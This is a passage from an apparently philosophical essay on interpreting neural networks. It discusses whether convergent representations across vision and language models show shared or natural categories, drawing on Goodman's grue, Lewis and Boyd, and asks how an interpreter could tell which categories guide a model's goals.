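Other evidence suggests that different networks come to treat the same things as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compared models trained on pictures with models trained on text. Using a set of captioned pictures, it measured how far the models agreed about which items were closest to each other. If a vision model places a picture of a beach near pictures of a harbour and a lake, a language model agrees to the extent that it places the beach's caption near the captions for the harbour and the lake. Agreement increased as the language models got better, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

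The two findings are compatible. Networks can agree about which things are alike even if there are many ways to divide their activations into units, just as two people can agree about which towns are close together but draw different regional boundaries. Agreement about similarity may matter more for interpreting goals than agreement about units. When the jeweller picks out green stones, an interpreter wants to know whether she will treat a green stone tomorrow as the same kind of thing. An interpreter of a network can look for the answer to a similar question in its activations without first deciding which units are basic.

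Convergence would be better evidence of shared categories than of natural ones. Networks learn from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write, so if they agree with one another or with us, they may have picked up human habits of classification. Goodman could accept this and say that the networks have inherited our preference for "green".

The agreement would support Lewis only if it persisted among networks that had little else in common. Suppose three networks learned without human labels, one from photographs, one from the echoes a bat hears and one from chemical measurements, and all three grouped trees together. That would suggest that the grouping reflects features that really occur together, as the features of a natural kind do on Boyd's account. It still would not show that being a tree is natural in Lewis's sense, which depends on how far the property is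 from fundamental physics.

An interpreter can use shared categories even if they aren't natural, as she could with the groupings in the alien's nervous system. But a language model's training data includes philosophers' writing about grue, so the model can probably represent grue as well as green. Like the lecturer who explains Goodman's puzzle, it may have the concept without using it to form expectations or goals. The interpreter therefore has to find out which categories guide the model's behavior, and she can't do this just by finding a category in its activations.
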